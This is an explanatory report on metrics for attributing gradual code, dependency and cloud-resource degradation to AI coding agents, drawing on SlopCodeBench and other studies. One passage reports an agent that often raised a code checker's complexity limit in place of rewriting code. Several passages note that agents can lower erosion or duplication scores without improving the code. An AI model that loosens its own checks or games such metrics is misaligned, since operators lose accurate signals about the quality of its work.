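# Metrics for attributing gradual system degradation to specific AI agents

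## What gradual degradation is, and what it means to attribute it

An AI agent is a deployed combination of a language model, the software around it, its instructions and its permissions that acts on a system such as a codebase or a cloud account. Gradual degradation is a lasting change that makes the system more expensive to run, or harder to change or trust, even while it still works. Attributing degradation means estimating how much of it a particular agent caused. This is hard because the damage usually builds up from many changes that each look ordinary, and people and other agents are usually changing the same system at the same time.

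*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product that Lopopolo's team built at OpenAI, in which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote every line. The code is kept in a repository, which stores the files and the history of changes to them. Each recorded set of changes is a commit, and an agent submits one or more commits for review as a pull request. In five months Codex wrote about a million lines, and the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Human review was optional, and agents reviewed and revised the changes until the agent reviewers had no more objections. The product worked, and hundreds of people inside the company used it. But Codex copied the patterns it found in the repository, including poor ones, and the code drifted. For a while the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up. Lopopolo reports this time but gives no figures for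 the drift itself.

Passing tests offers limited protection against gradual degradation. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Carlini set 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the compiler had 100,000 lines of code and a 99% pass rate on most compiler test suites. By then, new features and bug fixes frequently broke code that had worked, and the agents often reimplemented functions that the codebase already contained.

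Degradation can affect a system's dependencies and cloud resources as well as its code. A dependency is an outside package of code that a system relies on, and each one brings its own updates and faults. A cloud resource is something an operator (the person or organisation that runs the system) rents from a provider, such as a server, a database or a disk snapshot, and many cost money until someone deletes them. An agent that adds a package to save ten lines of code, or leaves a test server running, has made a change that works, but the operator now has more to maintain or pay for.

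The early signs of degradation tend to appear during the next change to the system. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), a developer's account of building an analytics dashboard with agents, describes two: small adjustments touch more and more files, and changes start to break what used to work. For instance, changing how users pick a date range required edits in over 40 files, because the code passed the same request parameters separately at every level.

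### Debt, aging and the laws of software evolution

Programmers described this sort of decline long before AI agents existed. Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, compared shipping first-draft code to going into debt, and the idea became known as technical debt. Immature code may work fine and satisfy the customer, and shipping it speeds up development as long as the programmers soon rewrite it. The time they lose to its flaws in the meantime is the interest. The entry *Technical Debt* on Martin Fowler's website points out that the dynamics do not really match those of a loan, since teams that skimp on quality lose their speed advantage within weeks. The comparison also fits attribution poorly because the agent that takes a shortcut and the agent slowed by it can be different. If one agent takes a shortcut in March to finish quickly and another loses time editing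 the same code in June, a log of task times makes the second agent look slow.

Parnas, in *Software Aging* (1994), gave two causes of decline. Owners may fail to update a program as its users' expectations rise, so it ages even though nobody has changed it. People who never understood the original design may also change the program, each time adding an exception that later maintainers must learn. Parnas distinguished both from what he called kidney failure, the slowdown that occurs when a program fails to release memory or lets its files pile up. All of these problems affect an operator, but they need different fixes. A script can often clear out old files in an afternoon, while repairing a muddled structure takes someone who understands it.

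The claim that systems normally decline comes from work on OS/360, an IBM operating system. *A model of large program development* (Belady and Lehman, 1976) proposed that a system's disorder grows over time unless someone works specifically to contain it. *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* (Lehman, 1996) restated this as the second of eight laws: a program's complexity increases as it evolves, unless work goes into maintaining or reducing it. Lehman called that work anti-regressive and noted that it leaves less effort for new features. The Fridays at OpenAI were anti-regressive work. Under Lehman's sixth law, a program must keep gaining functions to keep its users satisfied, so growth in size is not evidence of bad work.

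"Laws" is a strong word for this pattern. Critics objected that it might be specific to IBM and its methods in the 1970s, and that the statistics were thin. Lehman conceded that even his best case had only some twenty data points, and called the laws an emerging theory that drew on many inputs besides the statistics. Herraiz (2013), in a survey of the laws' history, notes that most studies confirming or questioning them appeared only after 1996. The second law is best taken as a warning about what to expect by default. Whether complexity grows in a given system, and how fast, still has to be measured.

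### Stocks and flows

A stock is how much of something exists at one time: duplicated lines, unused servers, gigabytes of old snapshots. A flow is how much of it arrives or leaves during a period. If S₀ is the stock at the start, A the amount added and R the amount removed, the stock at the end is

S₁ = S₀ + A − R.

Belady and Lehman plotted both for OS/360. The stock, its size in modules, rose from release to release in a more or less straight line, with a ripple around that line. The net flow, A − R, mostly stayed below about 400 modules per release. It exceeded that level three times. The first time was followed by an unplanned clean-up release, and the next two by releases with slipped schedules and disappointing performance, the last of which ended with the system splitting in at least two. They had 21 sets of observations, and they warned that a good statistical fit does not establish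 a cause unless knowledge of the process supports it.

Confusing stock with flow leads to unfair verdicts. An agent that joined a decayed repository last month did not create the large stock of degradation already there, so it should be judged by its own flow. A flat stock can also be mistaken for good health. If the OpenAI team had measured its codebase every Friday evening, the codebase might have looked stable for months, even though large amounts of degradation were being added and removed, and people were spending their time on the removal.

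*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured both a level and a rate for coding agents. In this benchmark, an agent writes a program to a first specification and then extends its own code through several further stages, with no memory of the earlier conversation. The benchmark has 36 problems and 196 stages, and its main comparison covers 15 models. One measure is structural erosion, the share of a codebase's complexity that sits in functions already above a complexity threshold. Erosion averaged 0.68 for the agents, twice the 0.34 average for the latest versions of 473 open-source Python repositories. It rose by 0.0264 per stage for the agents, about five times the median of 0.0053 per step between sampled commits in the repositories' histories. The comparison of rates needs some caution, because a stage always adds a whole feature, while a step between commits may cover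 much less work or much more. Erosion is also a share, so the simple sum above does not apply to it, and an agent can lower it by adding plenty of simple code without repairing anything.

### Three questions in one complaint

"The agents are ruining our codebase" contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence. Suppose static analysis, which checks code for possible faults without running it, produces 1,000 warnings for a repository in January and 1,600 in June. Three agents worked on the repository in between.

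By this count, the system has degraded by 600 warnings. Concluding this requires two readings of the same metric and some reason to think that the metric matters.

The operator has to estimate how much of the decline exceeds organic growth, the change that ordinary use and new features would have brought without the agents. If organic growth would have added 250 warnings, the excess is 350. But the 250 is an estimate of what would have happened in June without the agents, and it depends on the baseline, the state or trend against which the operator compares the system. Orlanski and colleagues found that erosion rose in 77% of agent runs but also in 53% of the human repositories, so a rise on its own is weak evidence of anything unusual.

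Suppose the commit history shows that agent A wrote the code behind 400 of the new warnings. A may simply have had the biggest tasks. Its effect is the difference between the June count and what that count would have been otherwise, which depends on the alternative being considered. If A had never worked and its features did not exist, the count might have been 1,300, making A's effect 300 warnings. If another agent had built the same features, the count might have been 1,520, making A's effect only 80. The figure of 300 includes warnings that come with having the features at all, which the operator asked for, so it is useful for deciding whether they were worth having. The figure of 80 isolates the effect of how A works, so it is useful for choosing a replacement.

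It is easy to mistake an answer to the first question for an answer to the third. Orlanski and colleagues also compared commits from before and after January 2024 in 321 of the human repositories. The later code was more eroded in 59% of them, with a median shift of 0.014. They call this consistent with a small rise in poor code once agent assistance became common, and it is. But the comparison divides commits by date, and the repositories had also aged, which under Lehman's second law would be enough to raise complexity with no agents involved.

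### Which agent is on trial

People say "the agent did it" about at least five different things, and each supports a different decision.

| Target of attribution | Example | Decision that depends on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents as a class | all coding agents | whether to let agents change the system at all |
| Product | Codex or Claude Code, whichever model it runs | which tool to buy |
| Model version | GPT 5.5 as against GPT 5.4 | whether to accept an upgrade |
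| Configured agent | one model with one set of tools, instructions and permissions | what to change in the set-up |
| Session | one run on one task | which commits to inspect or undo |

The benchmark results show fairly clearly that an answer for one row does not carry over to another. The average erosion of 0.68 describes agents as a class, while the averages for single models run from 0.49 for GPT 5.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. Erosion fell from 0.73 to 0.49 between GPT 5.2 Codex and GPT 5.5 but rose from 0.70 to 0.76 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, so newer versions are not better across all makers. Each model ran inside command-line software of the kind its maker supplies, so the software may account for part of the differences between models.

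Instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT 5.5 a prompt listing the wordy and over-engineered patterns to avoid, its erosion dropped from 0.49 to 0.21, about as much as the gap between the best and worst models. It also passed every test at 9.2% of stages, down from 14.8%. With the same prompt, GPT 5.4 produced code whose quality improved from the first stage to the last, so even if agents generally degrade code, that combination of model and prompt did not.

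*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* describes a smaller case from practice. The developer allowed the agent to raise the limits in a code checker when a rewrite seemed unnecessary or impossible. The agent did this often for only one rule, the limit on the number of independent paths through a function. This was also the only rule for which the developer hadn't written that raising the limit should be a rare exception. An operator who attributed the resulting complexity to the model would have replaced the model instead of adding the missing guidance.

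Upgrades raise the same problem over time. *Astra for Coding* (2026) is a developer's report of running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra unsupervised for 35 hours. The model edited files through dense, nearly unreadable scripts, which the developer did not expect based on earlier OpenAI models. In Codex, some subagents never used the editing tool, while in Pi, a different software shell, the model mostly used it. This is one person's experience with no controlled comparison, so it does not support a general claim about the model, but it does give an operator reason to measure again after changing the model or the shell.

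A single session is a poor guide to the agent that ran it. GPT 5.5, at the other end of the table, averaged 0.49 with a spread of plus or minus 0.20, so a comparatively tidy agent can easily have one bad run.

### Authorship, causation and responsibility

Authorship is a matter of record, such as which agent wrote particular lines or created a server. Causation depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Responsibility concerns who must answer for the result, which people settle by rule or agreement.

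One agent can cause degradation in code that another agent writes, because early choices constrain later ones. In one SlopCodeBench problem, an agent builds a code-search tool, at first for Python files only. Later stages add two more languages, then pattern matching, then three more languages. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the first version faces a series of rewrites that an extensible design would have avoided. The benchmark uses the same agent throughout, but if a second agent had taken over at the last stage, it would have written the ugliest code, and the first agent's design would have been much of the cause. The copying that Lopopolo describes has a similar effect, since a later agent reproduces the patterns that an earlier one left behind.

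Sometimes none of the agents is the cause. When the 16 agents in Carlini's experiment tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. In the history, the change would appear under whichever agent wrote last. Carlini traced the problem to his setup, which gave the agents one giant task they could not divide. He built a new test harness that let each agent work on different files, so they could make progress in parallel.

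The Linux kernel project's rules separate responsibility from authorship. According to the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an AI agent must not add the "Signed-off-by" line, because only a human can certify a contribution's legal origin. The human submitter reviews the code and takes full responsibility for it. Authorship went in a separate line, in a format that gave the tool's name and the model version. This identified the product and model, but not the instructions, permissions or session. In July 2026, contributors on the Linux kernel mailing list discussed a patch that would remove the requirement for this line and leave the human's duties unchanged. The project would then still know who was accountable for a bad change, but would lose one way to find out which agent wrote it.

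## Measuring complexity, duplication and bloat in code

The common measures of code quality are easy to collect because static analysis can produce them, and most are decades old. SonarSource's *Understanding measures and metrics* lists cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity and duplicated lines among the measures that SonarQube, a widely used code checker, still reports in its 2026.5 release.

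### Branches and nesting

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, drew a program as a graph, with blocks of code as nodes and the possible moves between them as edges, and computed

v = e − n + 2p,

where e is the number of edges, n the number of nodes and p the number of separate graphs, which is 1 for a single function. A function that runs straight through has one edge and two nodes, so v = 1 − 2 + 2 = 1. One with a single if-else has four edges and four nodes, so v = 2. For an ordinary function, the answer is the number of two-way decisions plus one. Programmers often set the ceiling at 10 and relax it for long case statements, which score high but are easy to read.

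McCabe wanted a better limit for programs than length. His example was a 50-line program of 25 consecutive if-then tests, which can have 33.5 million distinct paths. Its cyclomatic complexity is 26. Nesting the same 25 tests inside one another leaves only 26 paths, but the complexity is still 26. The metric therefore gives the same score to two programs that are very different to test and to read.

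Cognitive complexity is a newer score than cyclomatic complexity for how hard control flow is to follow. SonarCloud, the hosted version of SonarQube, reports both. Cognitive complexity adds one point for each break in the straight-line flow, and another for each level of nesting around that break. Twenty-five `if` statements in a row score 25, while 25 nested ones score 1 + 2 + … + 25 = 325. The weights are a convention, so a function that scores 30 does not necessarily take twice as long to understand as one that scores 15.

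Both scores measure each function separately. An agent can split one tangled function into twelve that call each other in a tangled order, and all twelve will score well. Misleading names and badly placed data do not affect either score. A codebase where one small change requires editing 40 files could still have low complexity scores for every function.

Tools also count complexity differently. For VB.NET, SonarCloud adds a point to cyclomatic complexity for statements such as Exit and Throw, which are not decisions in McCabe's sense. Two readings are comparable only if they come from the same tool with the same settings.

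### Repeated lines and the Maintainability Index

Duplicated-line density is the number of duplicated lines divided by the total number of lines, usually given as a percentage. The Apache Software Foundation publishes a database query that computes it this way from SonarQube's data. The result depends heavily on what counts as a duplicate. In most languages, SonarCloud counts code as duplicated only if at least 100 successive tokens (single words or symbols) match, spread over at least 10 lines. The minimum is 20 lines for ABAP and 30 for COBOL, and Java has a separate rule.

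An agent that pastes a nine-line helper into forty files therefore adds 360 lines of copies that aren't counted as duplication. Density, like erosion, is also a proportion, so adding unrepeated code lowers it even if all the old copies remain.

The Maintainability Index combines several measures into one score, with higher values for code that should be easier to maintain. A common form is

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L,

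where G is the average cyclomatic complexity of the modules, L is their average length in lines, and V is their average Halstead volume, a measure of size based on how many operators and operands the code has and how varied they are. Length matters far more than branching in this formula. Doubling L costs 11.2 points, before any effect on V, while ten extra paths per module cost only 2.3. Because it uses averages, an agent can also raise the index by adding many short functions and leaving the worst one alone. Orlanski and colleagues accept such composites as broad summaries but consider them poorly suited to tracking the specific ways in which code changes. If the index drops by five points, the operator still has to find out why.

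### Erosion and verbosity

For SlopCodeBench, Orlanski and colleagues built two metrics around coding agents' tendencies to patch new logic into existing functions and to write more code than the job needs.

The metric for the first habit is structural erosion. It starts by giving each function f a complexity mass,

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f),

where CC is cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is the number of source lines. The square root keeps length from swamping complexity. With the threshold set at a CC of 10,

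erosion = (mass of functions with CC > 10) / (mass of all functions).

Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, and four functions with a CC of 5 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200, and each small one has a mass of 5 × 4 = 20, so erosion is 200/280 = 0.71. An agent then adds a feature that needs four more decisions and 21 more lines. If it adds the code to the large function, that function grows to a CC of 24 and 121 lines, its mass becomes 24 × 11 = 264, and erosion rises to 264/344 = 0.77. If the agent puts the same logic in a new function, that function has a CC of 5 and a mass of about 23, and erosion falls to 200/303 = 0.66. The feature is the same in both cases, so the difference of 0.11 comes from where the agent chose to put it.

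Because of the cutoff at 10, an agent could reduce erosion from 0.71 to zero by dividing the 19 decisions in the example's large function among three functions with CCs of 7, 7 and 8, whether or not the split made sense. Orlanski and colleagues also tried cutoffs of 8 and 12 and two other treatments of length. The metric's relation to later success and cost was similarly weak in all nine versions.

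The metric for the second habit is verbosity:

verbosity = (lines that a rule flags or that duplicate other code) / (all lines).

A line that is both flagged and duplicated counts once. The flags come from 137 rules that match wasteful patterns in the code's syntax, such as rebuilding a list item by item when a filter would do. Like any measure of duplication, verbosity includes deliberate copies. Hugging Face's transformers library has the most notable score among the human repositories, 0.451, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

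### What SlopCodeBench found

The benchmark's 36 problems have between three and eight stages each. An agent starts from an empty directory, receives only a description of the program's external behaviour, and never sees the tests. One agent writes all the code, so there is no inherited degradation to subtract. Operators of live repositories rarely have such a clear record. The specifications keep adding features, so some of the measured rise comes from the tasks. Comparing two agents on the same problems largely removes this effect.

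Verbosity rose in 75.5% of runs, almost as often as erosion did. Between the first and last stages, the average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity (CC) of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average CC of the most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.0. Most of the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of flagged patterns grew by only 0.3%.

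On a problem called forge, for example, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 first wrote a 38-line main function with a CC of 13 that used a standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth and last stage, the function had 240 lines and a CC of 92, and its mass, by the formula above, had grown about eighteenfold. The agent had replaced the library with a handwritten loop containing a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options, with no shared helper.

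No agent passed every test at every stage of any problem. The table gives each model's results with a plain prompt, which told the agent only to solve the task and keep track of its dependencies.

| Model | Maker | Stages passing every test | Erosion | Verbosity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.5 | OpenAI | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.4 | OpenAI | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
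| GPT 5.4 Mini | OpenAI | 5.1% | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| GPT 5.3 Spark | OpenAI | 3.1% | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| GLM 5.1 | Z.ai | 9.7% | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Composer 2 | Cursor | 6.1% | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 4.6% | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| GPT 5.2 Codex | OpenAI | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax | 2.0% | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
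| Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 7.1% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 10.7% | 0.76 | 0.51 |

The quality averages leave out stages where an agent produced no program. If an agent crashes late in a problem, when its code would probably be worst, its average may make the code look cleaner than it is.

Three of the models also ran in more than one command-line program, which gives some idea of how much the software contributes. Kimi K2.5's erosion was 0.71 or 0.72 in all three of its set-ups. Erosion differed by 0.01 between two set-ups for GLM 5.1 and by 0.02 for MiniMax M2.7. The software mattered much more for correctness. GLM 5.1 passed the core tests, which cover the behaviour stated in the specification, at 40.3% of stages in Claude Code and 20.4% in OpenCode.

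The paper's text and tables are inconsistent in places. The text gives Opus 4.5 the highest pass rate on the core tests, 67.3%, but the table lists that figure for Opus 4.6 and 57.7% for Opus 4.5. An appendix also places the FastAPI project above the agents' average verbosity, although its score is 0.273 and the average is 0.44. Neither error affects the main findings.

### How fair the comparison with human code is

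Besides the twofold gap in erosion, the agents' code was more verbose than the code in the 473 human repositories, at 0.44 against 0.19. Only 18 of the repositories exceeded the agents' average verbosity. A repository's popularity made little difference to erosion, which averaged between 0.32 and 0.37 in every group from hobby projects to major frameworks. These results are decent evidence that the agents' programs look different from maintained human code. But the agents' programs are also young and built to a narrow specification, and in a small program one crowded main function can hold most of the mass.

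The evidence about direction is weaker. Verbosity rose in 68% of the human repositories with enough commits to compare, not far below the agents' 75.5%. Erosion rose in 53% of human repositories, but that figure covers only 196 of the 473. The groups differ more clearly in the size of the change per step. Verbosity grew by 0.0144 per stage for agents and by a median of 0.0022 per step for the repositories, and erosion grew about five times as much for agents.

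Those steps cover different amounts of work because Orlanski and colleagues drew up to 30 commits at random from each repository's history. One step between sampled commits would span about 100 commits in a project with 3,000, but only one in a project with 30. The comparison could therefore exaggerate or understate how fast agents degrade code, and "five times faster" has no clear unit. Dividing the change by lines added or features delivered would help.

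Having people and agents do the same work would be better still. In the design of *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), agents re-implement commits from a project's history so that researchers can compare how fast debt grows across the same releases. Two other projects hold the work constant to study later maintenance, and their findings differ. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) uses chains of two pull requests and suggests that agents add maintenance burdens that current metrics miss. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no measurable disadvantage for later agents once the inherited agent code passed all earlier tests.

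### What better prompts changed

Orlanski and colleagues tested two alternatives to the plain prompt on three OpenAI models. The "anti-slop" prompt asked for clean code without oversized functions and listed things to avoid, including needless defensive checks, variables used only once, heavy nesting and trivial wrappers. The "plan-first" prompt told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then tidy it. Each cell below gives the results for the plain, anti-slop and plan-first prompts, in that order.

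| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages passing every test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 / 0.42 / 0.55 | 0.46 / 0.31 / 0.40 | 11.2% / 11.2% / 8.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 / 0.28 / 0.39 | 0.33 / 0.24 / 0.30 | 10.7% / 9.2% / 9.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 / 0.21 / 0.29 | 0.32 / 0.21 / 0.25 | 14.8% / 9.2% / 8.2% |

Both prompts lowered erosion and verbosity for all three models. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 had lower erosion than the average human repository, so the twofold gap applies to agents with a plain prompt, not to agents in general. The paper's abstract reports reductions of up to a third in initial verbosity and erosion, but a later summary reports a reduction of up to 62.3% in initial erosion. Calculated from the table, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell by 57%.

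The prompts mostly improved initial quality. Quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per stage, with GPT 5.4 using the anti-slop prompt the only exception. Cost per stage rose by an average of 12.1%, and the share of stages passing every test fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the plan-first prompt.

The experiment cannot show whether planning helps, because the plan-first prompt included most of the same list of things to avoid. The lists also name some of the patterns the metrics count, so part of the gain may come from agents following a list rather than designing better programs.

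### Results for newer models

Newer models have since replaced most of those in the paper. Snorkel AI supports the benchmark, and its leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, included these results by November 2026. "Effort" is the setting for how much the model reasons.

| Model | Effort | Stages passing every test | Erosion | Verbosity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
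| Opus 5.5 | extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Opus 5.5 | medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| GPT 6 Astra | extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT 6 Astra | medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GLM 5.3 | extra high | 12.2% | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | extra high | 14.3% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| GPT 6 Sol | extra high | 13.3% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT 6 Sol | medium | 15.3% | 0.79 | 0.39 |

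Erosion has hardly improved, ranging from 0.47 to 0.79 in the newer runs compared with 0.49 to 0.76 in the paper. Verbosity looks lower. The effort setting makes a large difference for some models. Opus 5.5 went from 0.70 to 0.50 in the same version of Claude Code when effort was raised from medium to extra high. For attribution, a change of effort setting should count as a change of agent.

Verbosity figures from different dates may not be comparable. Snorkel AI listed GPT 5.5 at 0.269 in June 2026 and at 0.319 by November, although its erosion and software version were unchanged. The scoring probably changed, since the leaderboard now describes 341 patterns, while the paper has 137 rules. The leaderboard also gives a share of flagged lines that is higher than verbosity for every model, which is impossible if verbosity includes all flagged lines. It lists GPT 5.4 three times without explanation,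 with erosion of 0.28, 0.39 and 0.51, which match the values for the three prompts in the paper.

The leaderboard gives averages only, so it cannot show whether the newer models' code still gets worse from stage to stage.

### Copies that do not look alike

All the duplication measures so far look for similar text or structure. Programmers usually sort copies, or clones, into four types, as *Bidirectional Code Reuse in Software Redesign* (2026) explains. Type 1 clones are identical except for spacing and comments. Type 2 clones may also differ in names and fixed values, and type 3 clones in whole statements. Type 4 clones do the same job with different code. For instance, one function might remove repeated items from a list with a loop that records each item it finds, while another does it in one line by making the items dictionary keys. Token matching will not pair these functions because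 they share no long run of tokens. A programmer who changes how the system treats repeated items still has to find and edit both.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, expected agents to produce mainly type 4 clones, because a language model writes a function afresh where a person would copy and paste. They took 617 pull requests from crewAI, an open-source Python project, and used a model to turn each function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared every new function with every function already in the project, after excluding functions that someone had only moved or renamed. The score for a pull request is the highest similarity they found:

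redundancy = max over new functions f, and existing functions g, of cos(v(f), v(g)),

where v(f) is the vector for f, and the cosine is close to 1 when two vectors point the same way. The average was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people, a statistically significant difference.

Older metrics barely separated agents' code from people's. Across 3,858 pull requests from popular Python projects, agents added an average of 23.8 lines per changed file and people added 23.0. About 85% of file changes from both groups combined scored zero for cyclomatic complexity. Reviewers' comments were also more often neutral or positive on agents' pull requests than on people's. An operator who relied on complexity scores and reviewers' complaints could easily have missed a difference in code reuse.

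However, the score is a maximum, so a pull request with ten new functions has ten chances of a high score, and agents would look worse if they added more functions per pull request. Huang and colleagues do not say how they score a pull request that adds no function. If they score it zero, part of the gap may reflect how often each group adds functions. The gap was also widest at medium similarity, between 0.3 and 0.8, where two functions may resemble each other without doing the same job. The result supports the claim that agents reuse less code in this one project, but it is not a count of type 4 clones.

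Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, tested reuse more directly and with newer models. They built 75 chains of five tasks on established Python libraries, each with a reference solution that calls particular existing functions. They count one of those functions as re-implemented if the agent's code does not call it but calls at least 80% of the functions it relies on. The rule applies only to functions that rely on at least three others, so it misses small helpers.

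Ma and colleagues found that the share of chains containing a re-implementation rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% after the fifth, while pass rates barely moved. This share cannot fall, because a chain still counts after its first copy. If every task carried the same independent 13.8% chance of a first copy, 52% of chains would have one after five tasks, close to the observed figure. The results show duplication accumulating at a fairly steady rate, which can happen without agents getting worse at each task.

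Other results do suggest a change in behaviour. At the second task, agents called 83.9% of the relevant functions they had written, but this fell to 69.1% by the fifth, even though they opened nearly all of them each time. The prompt also had a strong effect. Qwen3.7-plus, a model from Alibaba, reused 67.8% of earlier functions when the prompt listed their names and purposes. When the prompt gave their full source code, it reused 29.2%, about the same as with no information. By the last task, 94.7% of chains contained a re-implementation when the prompt gave source code, compared with 69.3% when it gave the list. The list came with encouragement to reuse the functions and the source code did not, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the encouragement from that of the information provided.

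## Measuring dependency sprawl, storage growth and stale resources

An operator can treat the packages, files and servers that agents add to a system as inventories. The sum that links stocks to flows applies to each of them, with a separate account for each creator. For the items that creator i made,

Nᵢ(now) = Nᵢ(before) + Cᵢ − Rᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the number that i created during the period, and Rᵢ is the number of i's items that anyone removed. The accounts add up to the whole inventory as long as one of them holds the items whose creator nobody recorded.

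Each removal is subtracted from the creator's total, whoever does the deleting. If agent A creates 100 test databases in a month and an engineer deletes 90 of them, A's total grows by 10. This correctly measures what A left behind but omits the engineer's work, so the operator also needs to record who removed each resource. Otherwise, an agent that cleans up after itself looks the same as one that leaves the job to someone else.

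### Counting packages

A project's manifest file lists the packages it requires, called direct dependencies. Transitive dependencies are the packages that those packages require in turn. The package manager installs both kinds and often records their exact versions in a lock file.

The count depends heavily on which of these files it comes from. Kitada, Higo and Kula (2026), in *Agentic Dependency Transformations*, asked an agent running GPT 5.4 to list every outside package that Flask, a Python web framework, depends on. With the manifest and lock files available, the agent listed 114 packages. Without them, it searched the code, tests and documentation and listed 28. Only 27 of the 114 came from Flask's main manifest, and 54 appeared only in the lock file. The researchers ran each condition once, so some of the gap may be chance, but most of it comes from the transitive packages. An operator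 should count direct and transitive packages separately, since the agent chooses the direct ones and the developers of those packages choose most of the transitive ones.

Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, compared three lists of packages for each program an agent wrote: those it declared in its first manifest, those the package manager installed, and those the program loaded when it ran. They gave 50 tasks in four languages to Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini Code Assist, and ran each program in a clean container with only the language's own tools. One of their measures is the inflation ratio,

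ρ = (packages installed) / (packages declared).

For instance, installing from a manifest that names only pandas, a Python library for data analysis, also installs five other packages, so ρ = 6. The average ρ was 2.06 for Python, 3.97 for Java and 11.40 for JavaScript. An agent that adds one line to a JavaScript manifest can add ten packages to the system.

*AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) reported a much higher ratio for Python in an earlier estimate, about 12, with a project typically declaring 3 packages and loading 37. The prompt may explain part of the difference. Vangala and Malik told the agents to declare transitive packages too, which lowers ρ because more of the installed packages are already declared.

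An unused package is one that the project declares but never loads. About 5% of declared packages were unused in Python and Java, and about 49% in JavaScript. In JavaScript, Claude Code's programs loaded an average of 93% of the packages they declared, compared with 21% for Codex and 4% for Gemini Code Assist. A program can work while loading almost none of the packages it declares, but figures this low may partly reflect how the researchers matched files to packages. The test also covers a single run, so a package that handles only a rare kind of input would look unused. Some C++ libraries are compiled into the program, so a check at runtime can't detect them. Before removing a package, an operator would want records from the whole test suite and some weeks of real use.

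People's code also contains many unused packages, but the best-known figure is hard to compare because two papers report it differently. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) cites a 2021 study of Maven, Java's main package system, as finding that 75% of dependencies were unused. Vangala and Malik cite a 75.1% figure for Maven as the share of published packages with at least one unused dependency, which could be true even if a much smaller share of dependencies were unused. Either figure can serve as a baseline for an agent only if the operator measures the agent's packages in the same way.

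A package can be in use and still be unnecessary. Vangala and Malik selected tasks that a language's standard library could handle alone, and Claude Code declared at least one outside package in 91.8% of them. Codex did so much less often in Python and JavaScript. The prompt asked every agent for a manifest listing all dependencies, which could have suggested that there should be some, so the rate may be lower without that request.

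Sprawl also includes several packages doing the same job. A Python project might use requests, httpx and aiohttp to fetch data over the web. To measure this, the operator assigns each direct dependency a job and counts the packages beyond the first for each job. Three packages for web requests and two for reading dates would give a surplus of 2 + 1 = 3. Someone has to decide what counts as the same job, and two overlapping packages may each have a feature that the project needs.

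Agents' package choices vary enough to make this kind of surplus likely. When Vangala and Malik ran Claude Code three times on each task, it never declared the same set of packages all three times. In Python, the three runs together named an average of 5.5 different packages, of which only 0.2 appeared in every run. Those runs started from scratch, whereas an agent in an established project can see which packages are already there, so its choices may vary less.

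### How agents add and remove packages

Two studies of the same collection of public pull requests report very different numbers of packages added by agents. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) reports 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 pull requests by agents. Of these changes, 45% (about 24,000) were additions, 29.5% removals and 25.5% updates. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) reports only 2,128 additions, in 1.3% of the 26,760 pull requests examined.

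The second study covered four languages instead of seven package systems and left out lock files, where a single new package can add dozens of entries. It probably also missed some additions. Only 9 of 7,480 pull requests in TypeScript and JavaScript were counted as adding a package, although 38.1% of them imported outside packages. The true number of deliberate additions is likely between the two studies' counts. Twist and Zhang also note that much of the variety in new packages came from a few pull requests that set up whole projects, so an average per pull request describes hardly any of them.

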